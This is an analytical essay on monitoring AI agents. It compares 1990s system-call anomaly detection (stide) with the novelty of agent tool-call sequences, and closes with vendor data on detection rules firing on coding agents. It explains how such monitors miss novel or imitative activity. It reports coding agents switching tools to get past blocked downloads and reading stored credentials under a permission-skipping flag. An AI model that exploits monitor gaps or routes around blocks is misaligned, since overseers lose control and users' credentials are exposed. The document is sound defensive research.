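# Workflows that AI agents compose as they run, and why new action sequences defeat pattern-based monitoring

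## Why did recorded action sequences work as a baseline for ordinary programs?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a mailbox search or a command line. Each action it takes is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments passed to it, such as a search term. The agent sees the result of one call before it chooses the next, so nobody writes its workflow in advance, and its calls may come in an order that has never occurred before. That is awkward for security monitoring, which has long looked for activity that resembles known attacks or departs from past behaviour. For ordinary programs, comparing the order of actions with past behaviour worked well, as researchers found on Unix computers in the 1990s.

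A Unix program must go through the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. Each such request is a system call, with a short name such as *open*, *read* or *close*, and the ordered list of these calls is the program's trace. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), a group based at the University of New Mexico, tested whether traces could serve as a baseline, a record of normal behaviour from which departures raise an alarm. Most earlier work of this kind had profiled human users. The group instead profiled programs, and only those that run with the administrator's full privileges, such as mail and print services. An intruder who takes over one of these can do the most damage, and each does a limited job that changes little over time.

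The group recorded little about the calls besides their order. They left out timing and arguments, such as which file a call opens, because they wanted to find out how well the simplest assumption would work.

### The method

The 1996 version stored pairs: for each call, which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with exact runs of consecutive calls. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, then gave this version the name stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding". A run of n consecutive calls is an n-gram, or simply a window. The algorithm is short:

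1. Choose a window length n.
2. Move the window across every normal trace, one call at a time, and store each distinct run of n calls once. How often a run occurs does not matter.
3. Move the same window across a new trace and look up each run. A run that is missing from the stored set is a mismatch.
4. Raise an alarm when mismatches pile up. Warrender and colleagues counted the mismatches among the latest 20 windows and set a threshold on that count. Hofmeyr and colleagues had instead measured in how many positions a new window differs from the nearest stored one.

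The 1996 paper includes this eight-call trace: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call *mmap* maps a file into memory; *getrlimit* looks up a resource limit.) A trace of L calls contains L − n + 1 windows of n consecutive calls. With n = 3, this trace has six windows, all different. Suppose *open* replaces *mmap* as the fourth call.

| Window | Normal trace (stored) | Changed trace | In the stored set? |
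|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, open | no |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, open, open | no |
| 4 | mmap, open, getrlimit | open, open, getrlimit | no |
| 5 | open, getrlimit, mmap | open, getrlimit, mmap | yes |
| 6 | getrlimit, mmap, close | getrlimit, mmap, close | yes |

One changed call can cause at most n mismatches, where n is the number of calls in a window, so windows of three calls give at most three. The call in position i appears only in the n windows that start at positions i − n + 1 to i, or in fewer near either end of the trace. A program that makes one unusual call therefore causes a short run of mismatches, after which the trace matches again. Several unfamiliar calls in a row cause a longer run. Yu and Kim (2021), in *Using a Neural Network to Detect Anomalies given an Ngram Profile*, give 2n − 1 consecutive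 mismatches as the worst case for a window made up entirely of unrecorded calls. The method depends on such runs being rare in harmless work.

### Results on real programs

The hardest early test was *sendmail*, a large mail program with many options. The researchers wrote 112 messages that varied in features such as length, content, sender and forwarding, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls while the program handled them. Using windows of 10 consecutive calls, Hofmeyr and colleagues needed only 1,318 distinct windows to cover the whole recording. The file-transfer server *ftpd* needed 1,017, and the print program *lpr* needed 198.

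The *sendmail* traces used 53 different calls, which could form 53^10, or about 1.7 × 10^17, windows of length 10. The stored set holds roughly one in 130 trillion of them. As Hofmeyr and colleagues conceded, this comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the program's code could never generate most of those combinations.

They then ran attacks against the three programs and compared the traces with the stored sets:

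| Program | Event | Mismatching windows | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendmail | buffer overflow through the system log | 248–529 | 17–30% |
| sendmail | command-line option misused to append to a file | 92 | 25% |
| sendmail | "decode" alias misused to write a file | 7–22 | 1–2% |
| lpr | file overwritten through the print queue | 242 | 9% |
| ftpd | misconfiguration that lets users run programs | 496 | 38% |
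| sendmail | two attacks that failed | 54 and 472 | 22% and 33% |
| sendmail | forwarding loop (a fault, no attack) | 21–108 | 10–18% |

Every event differed from the stored sequences, though the decode attack differed only slightly. The test could not have produced false alarms, because the stored set already included every variation of normal use that the researchers tested.

For a fairer test in live use, Hofmeyr and colleagues traced two weeks of printing on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 2,766 jobs in all. They built the stored set from 700 jobs and checked the rest against it. About one job in 100 raised a false alarm, or two a day. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs halved that rate. When they trained on the first 700 jobs chronologically, as a deployed system would, only six false alarms remained. Three of those came from a machine that was missing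 a file needed for printing, a fault an administrator would want to know about. They rightly called these results tentative, because they had only one program and one attack, and had set the alarm threshold to catch that attack.

Warrender and colleagues extended the tests to nine data sets, including 71,760 live *sendmail* traces. Stide with windows of six system calls detected 96.9% of intrusions on average, missing only two traces of a tampered login program. They also tried hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needs much more computation. Training these models on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods. The hidden Markov models were slightly more accurate on average, but no method performed best on every program. A variant of stide that also counted rare windows as suspicious consistently produced more false alarms.

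False-alarm rates differed by orders of magnitude between programs, but far less between methods on the same program. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of model. This suggests that stide worked because the traces were regular, since the algorithm itself does almost nothing.

### Why the set of windows stops growing

Forrest and colleagues traced this regularity to program code. A program's text does not change while it runs, and its system calls sit at fixed places in that text. Branches and function calls change which stretch of code runs next, so a complete run of any sizeable program may well produce a sequence that nobody has recorded before. But the order of calls within each stretch stays the same, so windows of six or ten calls are hardly ever new.

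A growth curve plots the number of distinct windows found so far against the number examined. It climbs steeply at first, when almost every window is new, then bends and runs nearly flat. For *sendmail* in 1996, the bend came after about 3,000 system calls, and runs of up to 1.5 million calls added essentially no new windows. The MIT print data grew little after about 1,000 jobs and ended at 876 windows of length 10. The curve rises in small steps because one unfamiliar ordering of calls produces several new neighbouring windows at once. Warrender and colleagues smoothed it by averaging curves from different starting points, and stopped recording once they found fewer than one new window per ten traces. For the MIT print jobs, which averaged about 1,080 calls each, that threshold is one new window in roughly 11,000 calls.

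If later work resembles earlier work, the slope of the curve when recording stops approximates the share of harmless windows that will mismatch from then on. False alarms should therefore be rare if the curve has flattened by that point, but no amount of tuning can ensure this if it is still steep.

Every such curve eventually levels off, because a finite list of calls allows only finitely many windows. For the baseline to work, the curve must level off while the stored set is still a tiny fraction of the possible windows. If it doesn't, the thousandth trace adds about as many new windows as the hundredth. An operator can then either stop recording and accept mismatches at that rate indefinitely, or keep storing new windows. Storing them gradually ruins the detector, because the set comes to include more and more of the windows that an attack would produce. In the limit, as Forrest and colleagues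 noted, every possible sequence counts as normal and nothing can raise an alarm. This didn't happen with the print data. Even with all the jobs from both weeks in the stored set, the known attack stood out as strongly as before.

Normal behaviour also differed between installations. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same print program at MIT and at the University of New Mexico. In one comparison, the sites shared only 141 windows, which were 40% of one set and 29% of the other. The attack could still be detected with either set, and the unfamiliar windows that revealed it were almost the same. So a flat curve shows that one installation's behaviour has settled, but it is little evidence about another's.

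The same authors expected this approach to work less well on actions chosen by people. Users' behavior is more varied than that of system programs and changes over time, and the authors suspected that such a simple method worked only because their data was so well structured. An AI agent picks each tool call after seeing the result of the last, and no program text fixes where its calls occur. An early bend in the curve is therefore not guaranteed for an agent, and only measurement can show whether there is one.

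### Why windows of six calls

Longer windows capture more context, but there are more of them to collect, so Warrender and colleagues needed a much larger training set at length ten than at length six. Hofmeyr and colleagues tried lengths from 2 to 30 and found that one decode trace produced no mismatches below length six. Above six, extra length made little difference to detection. They recommended six or slightly more, and used ten to leave a margin.

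The number became a convention that nobody could explain until Tan and Maxion (2002) repeated the experiments in *Why 6?*. Their explanation relies on the minimal foreign sequence, their term for a run of calls that never occurs in the normal traces, although every shorter run inside it does. Stide can detect such a sequence only if the window is at least as long as the sequence. They confirmed this by planting foreign sequences of length 2 to 9 in artificial data and trying windows of length 2 to 15. Stide detected the foreign sequence in every combination where the window was long enough and in no others.

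In the real data, the troublesome decode trace contained only one minimal foreign sequence, the six calls fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. Every other attack trace contained one of length two, so a window of two would have been enough without that file. The need for a window of six was therefore specific to this data set. Tan and Maxion added that the sequence might not even stem from the attack, since a little more normal data could perhaps have contained it. Their result also means that nobody can determine the right window length from normal traces alone, because foreign sequences occur only in the traces under test.

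### Where the method already struggled

*Sendmail* and the New Mexico print service had the worst false-alarm rates in the Warrender study. *Sendmail* is a complicated program and handled real mail from outside. Its training set of 4,190 traces was about ten times the size of the one for MIT's print jobs, yet it left more harmless windows uncovered. The New Mexico print data spanned fifteen months, compared with two weeks at MIT, and Warrender and colleagues guessed that the network and users' habits had changed during that time. Long traces are also a problem because a service that runs for weeks keeps accumulating mismatches, so stide counts only those in the latest 20 windows. Many traces contain about a thousand calls, so a false-alarm rate of one per thousand windows means roughly one false alarm per trace.

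Programs that do several things at once also produce more varied sequences, because calls from parallel work interleave by chance. When Yu and Kim profiled an Apache web server with windows of six calls, they first had to sort the calls by process and thread to keep this interleaving out of the baseline. They stopped training when fewer than 23 of the latest 10,000 windows were new, a far looser standard than the one for the print jobs. So many harmless mismatches remained that they trained a neural network to filter them.

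Training data must also be clean, since an intrusion during recording becomes part of the normal baseline. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the one attack they knew of on the print service because it needs 1,000 jobs in quick succession, and the system never handled more than 200 in a day. They admitted that the problem is much harder when nobody knows what the intrusion would look like. Recording in an isolated environment keeps intruders out, but it misses much of the normal behaviour of a program that interacts with the outside world.

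Some attacks don't change the order of calls. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password produces ordinary sequences, and so does one who gets hold of a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it. An attacker who knows the method can also try to make an intrusion imitate normal sequences.

Software updates also limited the method. Forrest and colleagues tied each stored set to one machine architecture, software version, configuration and pattern of use, and re-ran their test messages for every variant of *sendmail* they examined. In the later study, some of the tampered programs were easy to catch because the intruder had installed a different version from the one on record, not because of the tampering itself, so a legitimate upgrade could set off the same alarm.

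## How often does an agent act in an order never recorded before?

Whether new orders become rare in an AI agent's traces, as they did in those of print and mail programs, depends on how evenly the agent chooses among its tools. An agent with eight tools can make 12 calls in 8^12 possible orders, about 69 billion, which is far more than any log could hold. That figure is only an upper limit, because most of these orders will never occur. For example, an agent that has just looked up a colleague's address will probably write to her next rather than check the weather.

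### How many orders are likely

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. If an agent picks its next tool with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy of that pick is −Σ p log2 p, in bits. An even choice among eight tools has an entropy of 3 bits, and a choice that always falls on the same tool has an entropy of 0. A choice with an entropy of H bits is as uncertain as an even choice among 2^H options.

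Earlier calls make some next calls more likely than others, so the number of typical sequences depends on the entropy of each call given all the calls before it. These entropies add up to the entropy of the whole trace. If they average H bits per call, a trace of L calls has about 2^(L × H) typical sequences, which together make up nearly all runs. The approximation is good for long traces but rough for traces of a dozen calls.

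| Consecutive calls | Possible orders with eight tools | Typical orders at 1.5 bits per call | Typical orders at 0.5 bits per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 512 | 23 | 3 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 512 | 8 |
| 12 | 68,719,476,736 | 262,144 | 64 |

If an agent has 64 typical orders, all equally likely, a log of 10,000 runs of 12 calls each will contain every order many times. If it has 262,144, the same log covers less than 4% of them, and about 96% of later runs follow a new order. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 300 recorded runs with 64 orders and 1.2 million with 262,144. Real agents use some orders much more often than others, so the share of new orders starts lower than in these examples but falls more slowly, because rare orders keep appearing.

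### Estimating novelty from a log

An operator can estimate novelty directly, without calculating entropy. The probability that the next run follows a sequence not yet recorded is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is N1/N, where N is the number of runs in the log and N1 is the number of sequences that occur exactly once. If 3,000 sequences occur exactly once in 10,000 runs, the next run has about a 30% chance of following a new sequence.

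This estimate works because the next run relates to the whole log in almost the same way as a run removed at random relates to the runs that remain. The removed run's sequence is missing from the others only if it occurred once in the log, which has probability N1/N. The estimate needs no list of possible sequences, but it assumes that later runs come from the same mix of work as earlier ones. A new model, tool or type of request breaks that assumption and will usually raise the real figure.

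*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) gives a related formula for the number of runs needed to see a single rare branch of behaviour. If a branch occurs in a share p of runs, an operator can be 95% sure of having seen it after n runs when (1 − p)^n is below 0.05. That takes 299 runs for a branch that occurs in 1% of runs, and 2,995 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

The three IBM researchers ran a toy calculator 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4/5. Three agents shared the job: one to break up expressions, one to calculate, and a manager to delegate. In some runs the language model added parentheses around parts of the sum, so the calculating agent called a tool for evaluating them. In most runs the manager did arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. The developer had planned neither behaviour, even though the task was about as narrow as an agent can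 have.

### Small rates add up over a run

A monitor like stide compares windows, and one run contains many of them. A run of 45 calls, for example, contains 40 windows of six calls. If each window has a 1% chance of being new, the chance that all 40 are familiar is 0.99^40, or 67%, so 33% of runs would contain at least one new window.

That calculation treats the windows as independent, but a single unfamiliar call can make six of them new at once. If new windows always came in groups of six, a 1% rate would mean one group in every 15 runs on average, and only about 6% of runs would contain any. Real traces probably fall between the two figures. Longer runs are more likely to contain a new window under either assumption. At 200 calls, 86% of runs would contain one if windows were independent, and 28% would if new windows came in groups of six.

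### What counts as the same action

All these figures depend on which calls the operator treats as the same. Two runs that each search a mailbox, look up a contact and then create a calendar entry match if the operator compares only tool names. If the operator also compares arguments, the runs differ at the first call when one searches for "budget" and the other for "budget report". Almost every trace is new when arguments are recorded in full, but comparing only names can make very different traces look identical.

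The problem with names is worst for general-purpose tools. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), a report on workshops for curators of biological data, covers 153 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Of the 5,816 tool calls, 47% went to Bash, which runs whatever command the agent writes. The curators' agents used Bash to download articles, operate a specialised editing program and run Python scripts, all of which appear as the same action in a log of tool names.

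Whether it is more useful to compare actions by name alone or to include their arguments depends on the tools. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the agreement between repeated runs to predict whether an agent would succeed in three simulated environments: a household, a set of apps and a web shop. In the household, 41–60% of all steps used the command *go to*, which reveals little without the destination, and including arguments improved the predictions. In the app environment, agents called between 173 and 227 different functions. The names already separated most decisions, and names alone predicted success slightly better.

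An operator can also merge calls that differ only on the surface. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this for conversations, giving "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" the same label. The paper notes that process mining, the study of workflows from event logs, has long had the same problem with events too fine-grained to analyse. Merging makes traces more regular, but somebody has to decide what to merge, and a label broad enough to cover all harmless variants may also cover a harmful one.

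The order of actions becomes unclear when an agent issues several calls at once. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of traces from agents that develop research ideas, the median turn contains three calls, and one turn in 20 has five or more. A log can list three simultaneous calls in six orders, and five in 120, even if the agent decided the same thing each time. Sorting the calls within each batch would remove this artificial variety.

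The length of the compared sequence matters as much as the detail. Ma and colleagues point out that a measure comparing whole traces counts two runs as different if one has a single extra step. In one of their household tasks, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of its ten runs began by looking around, and the other five went straight to a countertop. All ten later reached the same situation and took identical actions from there. The 60 actions merged into 11 distinct situations with 14 distinct steps between them. Runs that differ as wholes can therefore share nearly all their parts, which is a reason to compare short windows of actions. However, a short window also captures less of what distinguishes an attack.

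### Repeated runs of the same task

The simplest experiment gives an agent the same task several times and counts the different orders in which it acts. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* with 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting. Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each task ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variety came from the models.

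Yagubyan measured order and arguments separately. Order similarity is based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, relative to the length of the longer list. It averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. Argument consistency, the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step, averaged 0.69. Steps where the two runs call different tools score zero, so this figure also reflects some differences in order. Much of the remaining variation was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

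On average, ten runs of a task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct orders, depending on the model. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" produced 2.4, compared with 1.6 for scheduling tasks. Such low numbers would make a baseline easier to build, but the tasks were short. Even those rated hard took only three calls on average, which leaves little room for the order to vary. Yagubyan also warns that the fixed outputs may make agents look more consistent than they are with real tools, whose results change.

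An earlier experiment used longer runs and fewer tools. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents could search, retrieve an article or give an answer. Each model tried each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The models averaged 4.2 to 5.4 steps per run, and 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences across the ten runs of a question.

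Neither experiment reports missing mass, but the counts put a limit on it. If ten runs produce k distinct orders, and k is below ten, at least one order must have occurred more than once. At most k − 1 can then have occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate for an eleventh run is at most (k − 1)/10. Applied to the averages, this gives the following approximate ceilings:

| Experiment | Model | Distinct orders in ten runs | Highest estimate that the next run is new |
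|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6 | 6% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 1.8 | 8% |
| Yagubyan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2 | 12% |
| Yagubyan | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 23% |
| Mehta | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Mehta | GPT-5 | 2.4 | 14% |
| Mehta | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 22% |
| Mehta | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 32% |

The true figures could be much lower than these upper limits if most orders occurred at least twice. Even at those limits, most repetitions of a short task would follow an order already recorded.

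Part of this variety comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Yagubyan used 1.0 and Mehta 0.7. Mehta also ran a smaller test at zero, with 20 questions and five runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro then produced a single sequence per question, while GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. An operator can therefore remove much of the variety between runs of the same request by lowering the temperature, but this does not affect how much requests differ or what the tools return.

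In both experiments, more varied action sequences went with more failures. Mehta's models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when ten runs produced one or two distinct sequences, but only 41–65% when they produced four or more. Difficult questions account for much of that gap, since they cause both detours and errors. An unfamiliar order may therefore be a useful hint that an agent is struggling, rather than a sign of attack.

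### How well earlier calls predict the next

Counts of how often one tool follows another can combine data from many tasks. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, collected these counts to save money, since an agent doesn't need to call the language model to choose the next tool when that tool is predictable. They recorded 322 runs, containing 6,014 tool calls, in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

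With earlier calls ignored, the entropy per call was 3.50 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 11 tools. Knowing the previous tool reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four. Some steps were nearly automatic, such as *look around*, which followed *go to* 88.7% of the time.

So the order is far from random, but it still allows an enormous number of traces. The runs averaged 18.7 calls, which at 1.93 bits per call comes to 36 bits, or about 69 billion typical sequences. Choosing freely among eight tools for 12 calls allows the same number. This estimate could be too high, because taking more than two earlier calls into account would lower the entropy. It could also be too low. Jia and Li's significance test implies 20 kinds of action, and therefore 8,000 possible sequences of three. Their 6,014 calls are too few to sample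 these properly, and sparse samples tend to make choices look more predictable than they are.

Their predictor also reflects this sparsity: it looks only at the last two tools, because matching three or more left far fewer past traces to learn from. In ScienceWorld, it reduced calls to the language model by 19–31%, depending on the model. It falls back on the model whenever its prediction is weak or it can't fill in the arguments, so a large part of the work was not predictable.

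Jia and Li then repeated the analysis on 15,980 traces from ToolBench, a collection of tasks for real web services, with 1,595 tools in use. Given the previous tool, the next had an entropy of 3.62 bits, 66% below the 10.64 bits that even choices would give. Jia and Li describe this difference as evidence of strong patterns, but part of it reflects that some tools are more popular than others, and they don't separate this from the effect of order. They do separate the two in ScienceWorld, where the previous tool removed 28% of the entropy. But they also deleted immediate repetitions of the same tool before counting, which probably made the ToolBench traces look less predictable than they were.

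Much of the regularity in programming work is repetition. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 80 programming tasks, five times each, with 17 tools. After a code search, the agents' next call was another code search 81.5% of the time. After an edit, it was a file read 55.9% of the time and a command only 8.0% of the time. After a file read, it was an edit 37.0% of the time.

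These percentages allow a rough estimate of entropy. The uncertainty about the next tool is at least 0.7 bits after a search and at least 1.3 bits after an edit. The median run had 21 rounds, which gives 20 transitions if each round counts as one call. Even at 0.7 bits per transition, there would be 2^14, or about 16,000, typical sequences. The true number could be smaller if calls before the most recent one also narrow the choice, or if an operator uses a single model, since the published percentages pool all 15 models.

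Repeated searching makes an agent's work look far more novel when complete traces are compared than when short windows of tool names are compared. If 81.5% of searches are followed by another search, a series of searches lasts 5.4 calls on average, but it can easily last three or nine, and each length makes a different complete trace. In windows of three calls, a long series only repeats "search, search, search".

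Some jobs concentrate their calls on far fewer tools than others. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents find suitable tools, reports entropies from 3.78 to 5.82 bits across its benchmarks, ignoring earlier calls. Half of all calls went to just two tools in the most concentrated benchmark and to 17 in the least concentrated. Calls in *IdeaTrail* were more concentrated still: 51.2% were for reading, 36.5% for retrieval, 9.5% for writing and 2.8% for local file searches. With the tools grouped this way, the entropy is 1.5 bits per call, again ignoring order.

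### Longer and more open tasks

Most of these results suggest that agents are predictable over a few steps. The evidence on longer work is less direct, but it suggests much more variety, since each extra step is another chance to diverge. Mehta found that questions with longer runs tended to have a larger number of distinct sequences, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.74 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match).

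Mehta also ran the four models on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. Each model attempted each task five times. The average run ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper reports how much run length varied, but not how many different sequences occurred. Length varied least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a mean of 53.3 steps and a standard deviation of 17.7% of that, or about nine steps. If lengths roughly follow a bell curve, only about 3% of pairs of its runs would have the same length. For GPT-5, whose runs were shorter, the figure is about 9%. Runs of different lengths can't have the same order, so exact repeats of a whole trace must be rarer than these figures.

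In these runs, the answer also depends on how much detail the log records. All four models had only one tool, the command line, so a log of tool names repeats the same word throughout every run and never contains a new window. In a log of complete commands, most windows are probably new. Neither log would make a useful baseline, so an operator would have to sort commands into categories with an intermediate level of detail, and the measured novelty would depend on the categories chosen.

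Another indirect sign comes from the app environment in the study by Ma and colleagues, where runs could last up to 50 steps. They tested whether the number of distinct sequences in ten runs predicts an agent's success. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, this count scored 0.48 to 0.53 in the app environment and 0.66 to 0.87 in the household one. A plausible explanation is that almost every run in the app environment was unique, so the count was close to ten for both easy and hard tasks and couldn't be used to tell them apart.

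Detailed actions seldom recur even within one run. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a tool that turns the traces of coding agents into graphs and merges repeated actions. Across 3,973 runs on SWE-bench Verified, merging made the graphs only 9.60–28.22% smaller on average, depending on the agent and model.

Much of this variety is harmless. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning agent traces into fixed workflows, lists the usual causes. Agents retry calls with badly chosen arguments, read documentation before they act, look up things they never use, and mix exploration with the work the task requires. Each of these adds or moves a call without changing the result, and longer tasks have more points where they can occur.

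The most extensive data on longer tasks come from Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools across 32 applications, where a task takes about 20 turns. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 7,003 runs by 22 models that attempted each of 108 tasks three times. It defined a task's usual path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs. Many tasks had a recognisable usual path. Of the 74 tasks with enough successful runs to compare, 58% had tool sets that overlapped by more than 0.6 on average across those runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

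Departures were still common. In cases where a model had both succeeded and failed at the same task, Lee found that 18.1% of calls went to tools outside the usual set. One such call raised the probability that the next would also be outside the set by 22.7 percentage points. If departures were independent, only about 2% of 20-call runs would have none. The true share is higher because departures cluster and some runs depart less often than others, but runs with no departures are probably still the exception in these cases.

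Lee's measure depends little on the order of tool calls. A run can call only the usual tools but in a new sequence, and a tool outside the usual set may have appeared in many earlier runs. Lee also tried measures based on sequences and got similar but weaker results. The 18.1% therefore suggests how often agents go outside their usual tools, but it doesn't estimate the missing mass.

Lee and Yagubyan report different points at which runs diverge. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of first differences occurred within the first two calls, whereas Lee found no clear gap between successful and failed runs until three quarters of the way through. Task length explains some of this, since the first two calls are most of a three-call trace. The measures also differed, as Yagubyan recorded the first difference of any kind, while Lee recorded departures from the usual tools that separated success from failure.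 Yagubyan recommends checking the first two calls as a low-overhead monitor, but this would miss most of what happens in a 20-call run.

### A stream of different tasks

Nearly all the repeated-run experiments keep the task fixed, while an agent in use receives a stream of different tasks. The entropy of its traces is then H(S) = H(S|T) + I(S;T), where S is the sequence of calls and T is the task. The first term is the variety that remains when the agent repeats one task, and the second is the variety that comes from the mix of tasks. Repeating a task measures only the first term. Because the second can't be negative, the results in the table above are a lower bound for a mixed stream of the same tasks.

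Yagubyan's list of the tools that each task should require gives some idea of the second part. Several tasks overlap; all three calculations, for instance, need a product search and a calculator. The 19 tasks require 15 different combinations of tools, 12 of which occur only once. By the Good-Turing formula, a twentieth task would have a 12/19, or 63%, chance of needing a new combination. The highest estimate for an eleventh run of the same task was 23%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of new tasks, because a benchmark's author chooses tasks to differ. An assistant that answers the same five requests all day would be far more predictable. Still, the mix of requests may matter more than the randomness of the model.

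No known published study measures how often a deployed agent produces a sequence missing from its own earlier log. An operator with a chronological record could easily estimate this by defining what counts as an action, counting the sequences or windows that occur once, and checking the estimate against the following month. The sessions in *Agents for Everyone* are close to suitable data because they record people's actual work with an agent, at about 38 calls each, but the report gives totals per tool and no sequence counts. Its 5,816 calls would also be too few for the standard of about one new window in 11,000 calls that Warrender and colleagues set for the MIT print jobs.

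Even a large log covers only the tools that existed when the operator recorded it. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026), a research agenda for analysing such records, notes that an agent's tools, roles and skills change during deployment. According to the paper, nobody has yet formulated a public data-mining task for traces under these conditions. It proposes a benchmark that would add and remove tools and test how well methods handle tools they have never encountered. When a tool is added, no stored window contains its name, so every window that includes it is new the first time it occurs, however many runs were recorded before.

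## What happens when fixed detection rules are applied to agents?

A detection rule is a description of harmful activity that somebody writes in advance, and a monitor raises an alarm when events match it. The rule doesn't depend on a log of earlier runs, so a new tool or an unfamiliar order of tool calls doesn't cause an alarm by itself. A rule works for an agent only if its description still separates harmful from harmless activity when the agent chooses the steps.

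### How a rule is written

Monitoring software records each event as a set of fields. When a program starts on a Windows machine, these usually include the time, the user, the program's name, the program that launched it and the full command line. A rule sets conditions on these fields. For example, a rule might block *certutil* if its command line contains a web address. Certutil is a Windows tool for managing certificates, but it can also download files, and intruders like it because it comes with Windows.

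Other rules combine several events within a time window, such as ten failed logins to one account in five minutes. An attacker who tries one password a minute stays below that limit, but extending the window to an hour would also flag employees who have forgotten their passwords.

Rules for agents apply the same idea to tool calls. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks each call before it runs. The system's 170 rules look for fixed strings or patterns in the command's text and in parameters such as the destination. It can allow the call, allow it with a warning, hold it for a person to review, or block it. Before matching, it undoes common disguises, such as commands written in character codes, so that trivial respelling doesn't defeat a pattern.

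A fixed detection rule can fire on harmless work, or it can miss a harmful combination of actions because nobody foresaw it.

### Alarms on ordinary work

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, gives field data on rules that fire on harmless work. The data cover seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines running coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Some of Sophos' rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos measured each category by how many machines its rules fired on, so an agent that repeats a blocked command all day doesn't inflate the figures.

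| Category | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (reading stored passwords and keys) | 56.2% | at most 10% |
| Execution (running suspicious commands) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | at most 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with an outside operator) | at most 4.1% | 34.0% |

The silent hits came from agents making network calls, launching other programs and writing command lines that resemble an intruder's. Nearly all the blocking hits fall into two categories, which include behaviour that used to be a strong sign of an attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), defenders have long given great weight to events such as a program decrypting browser credentials.

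One rule for that event accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits. In the example Sophos examined, Claude Code was using an add-on that controls a web browser, and the add-on decrypted browser data in order to work. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but thought the rule should have fired. In another case, a user had started Claude with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option. Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the contents of the Windows credential store.

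In another example, Codex tried to download the Python installer from python.org, the language's official site, using certutil, and a rule blocked the download. One second later it tried again with a different output path, and ten minutes later it tried several more variations. Three seconds after those failed too, it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files. A separate rule blocked that as well.

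Sophos points out that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. An agent does it routinely, because it responds to a blocked command as it would to any other result. The example also shows that the rules have to cover every method. If Sophos had written a rule for certutil but none for bitsadmin, the download would have gone through.

Older rules can also flag harmless agent activity. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch attackers who disguised commands with a string-formatting trick in PowerShell, Windows' scripting language. Agents now use similar formatting in PowerShell for ordinary purposes, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule.

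These data don't give a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, because Sophos didn't publish the number of machines or the number of agent sessions that triggered no rule. The percentages suggest small totals. The four rules behind the credential hits have shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. No smaller total fits all four, and percentages from a total in the thousands would be unlikely to match such small counts so closely. The shares of all blocking hits similarly fit a total of 73. If these totals are right, the week's evidence comes from a few dozen machines, all running one vendor's software.

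Not every alarm was necessarily false. In one case, Cursor wrote a script to the Windows startup folder, and a rule blocked it. Sophos couldn't determine what the script was for. Sophos describes the whole analysis as a first pass and says the shift in what rules catch "is not large yet".

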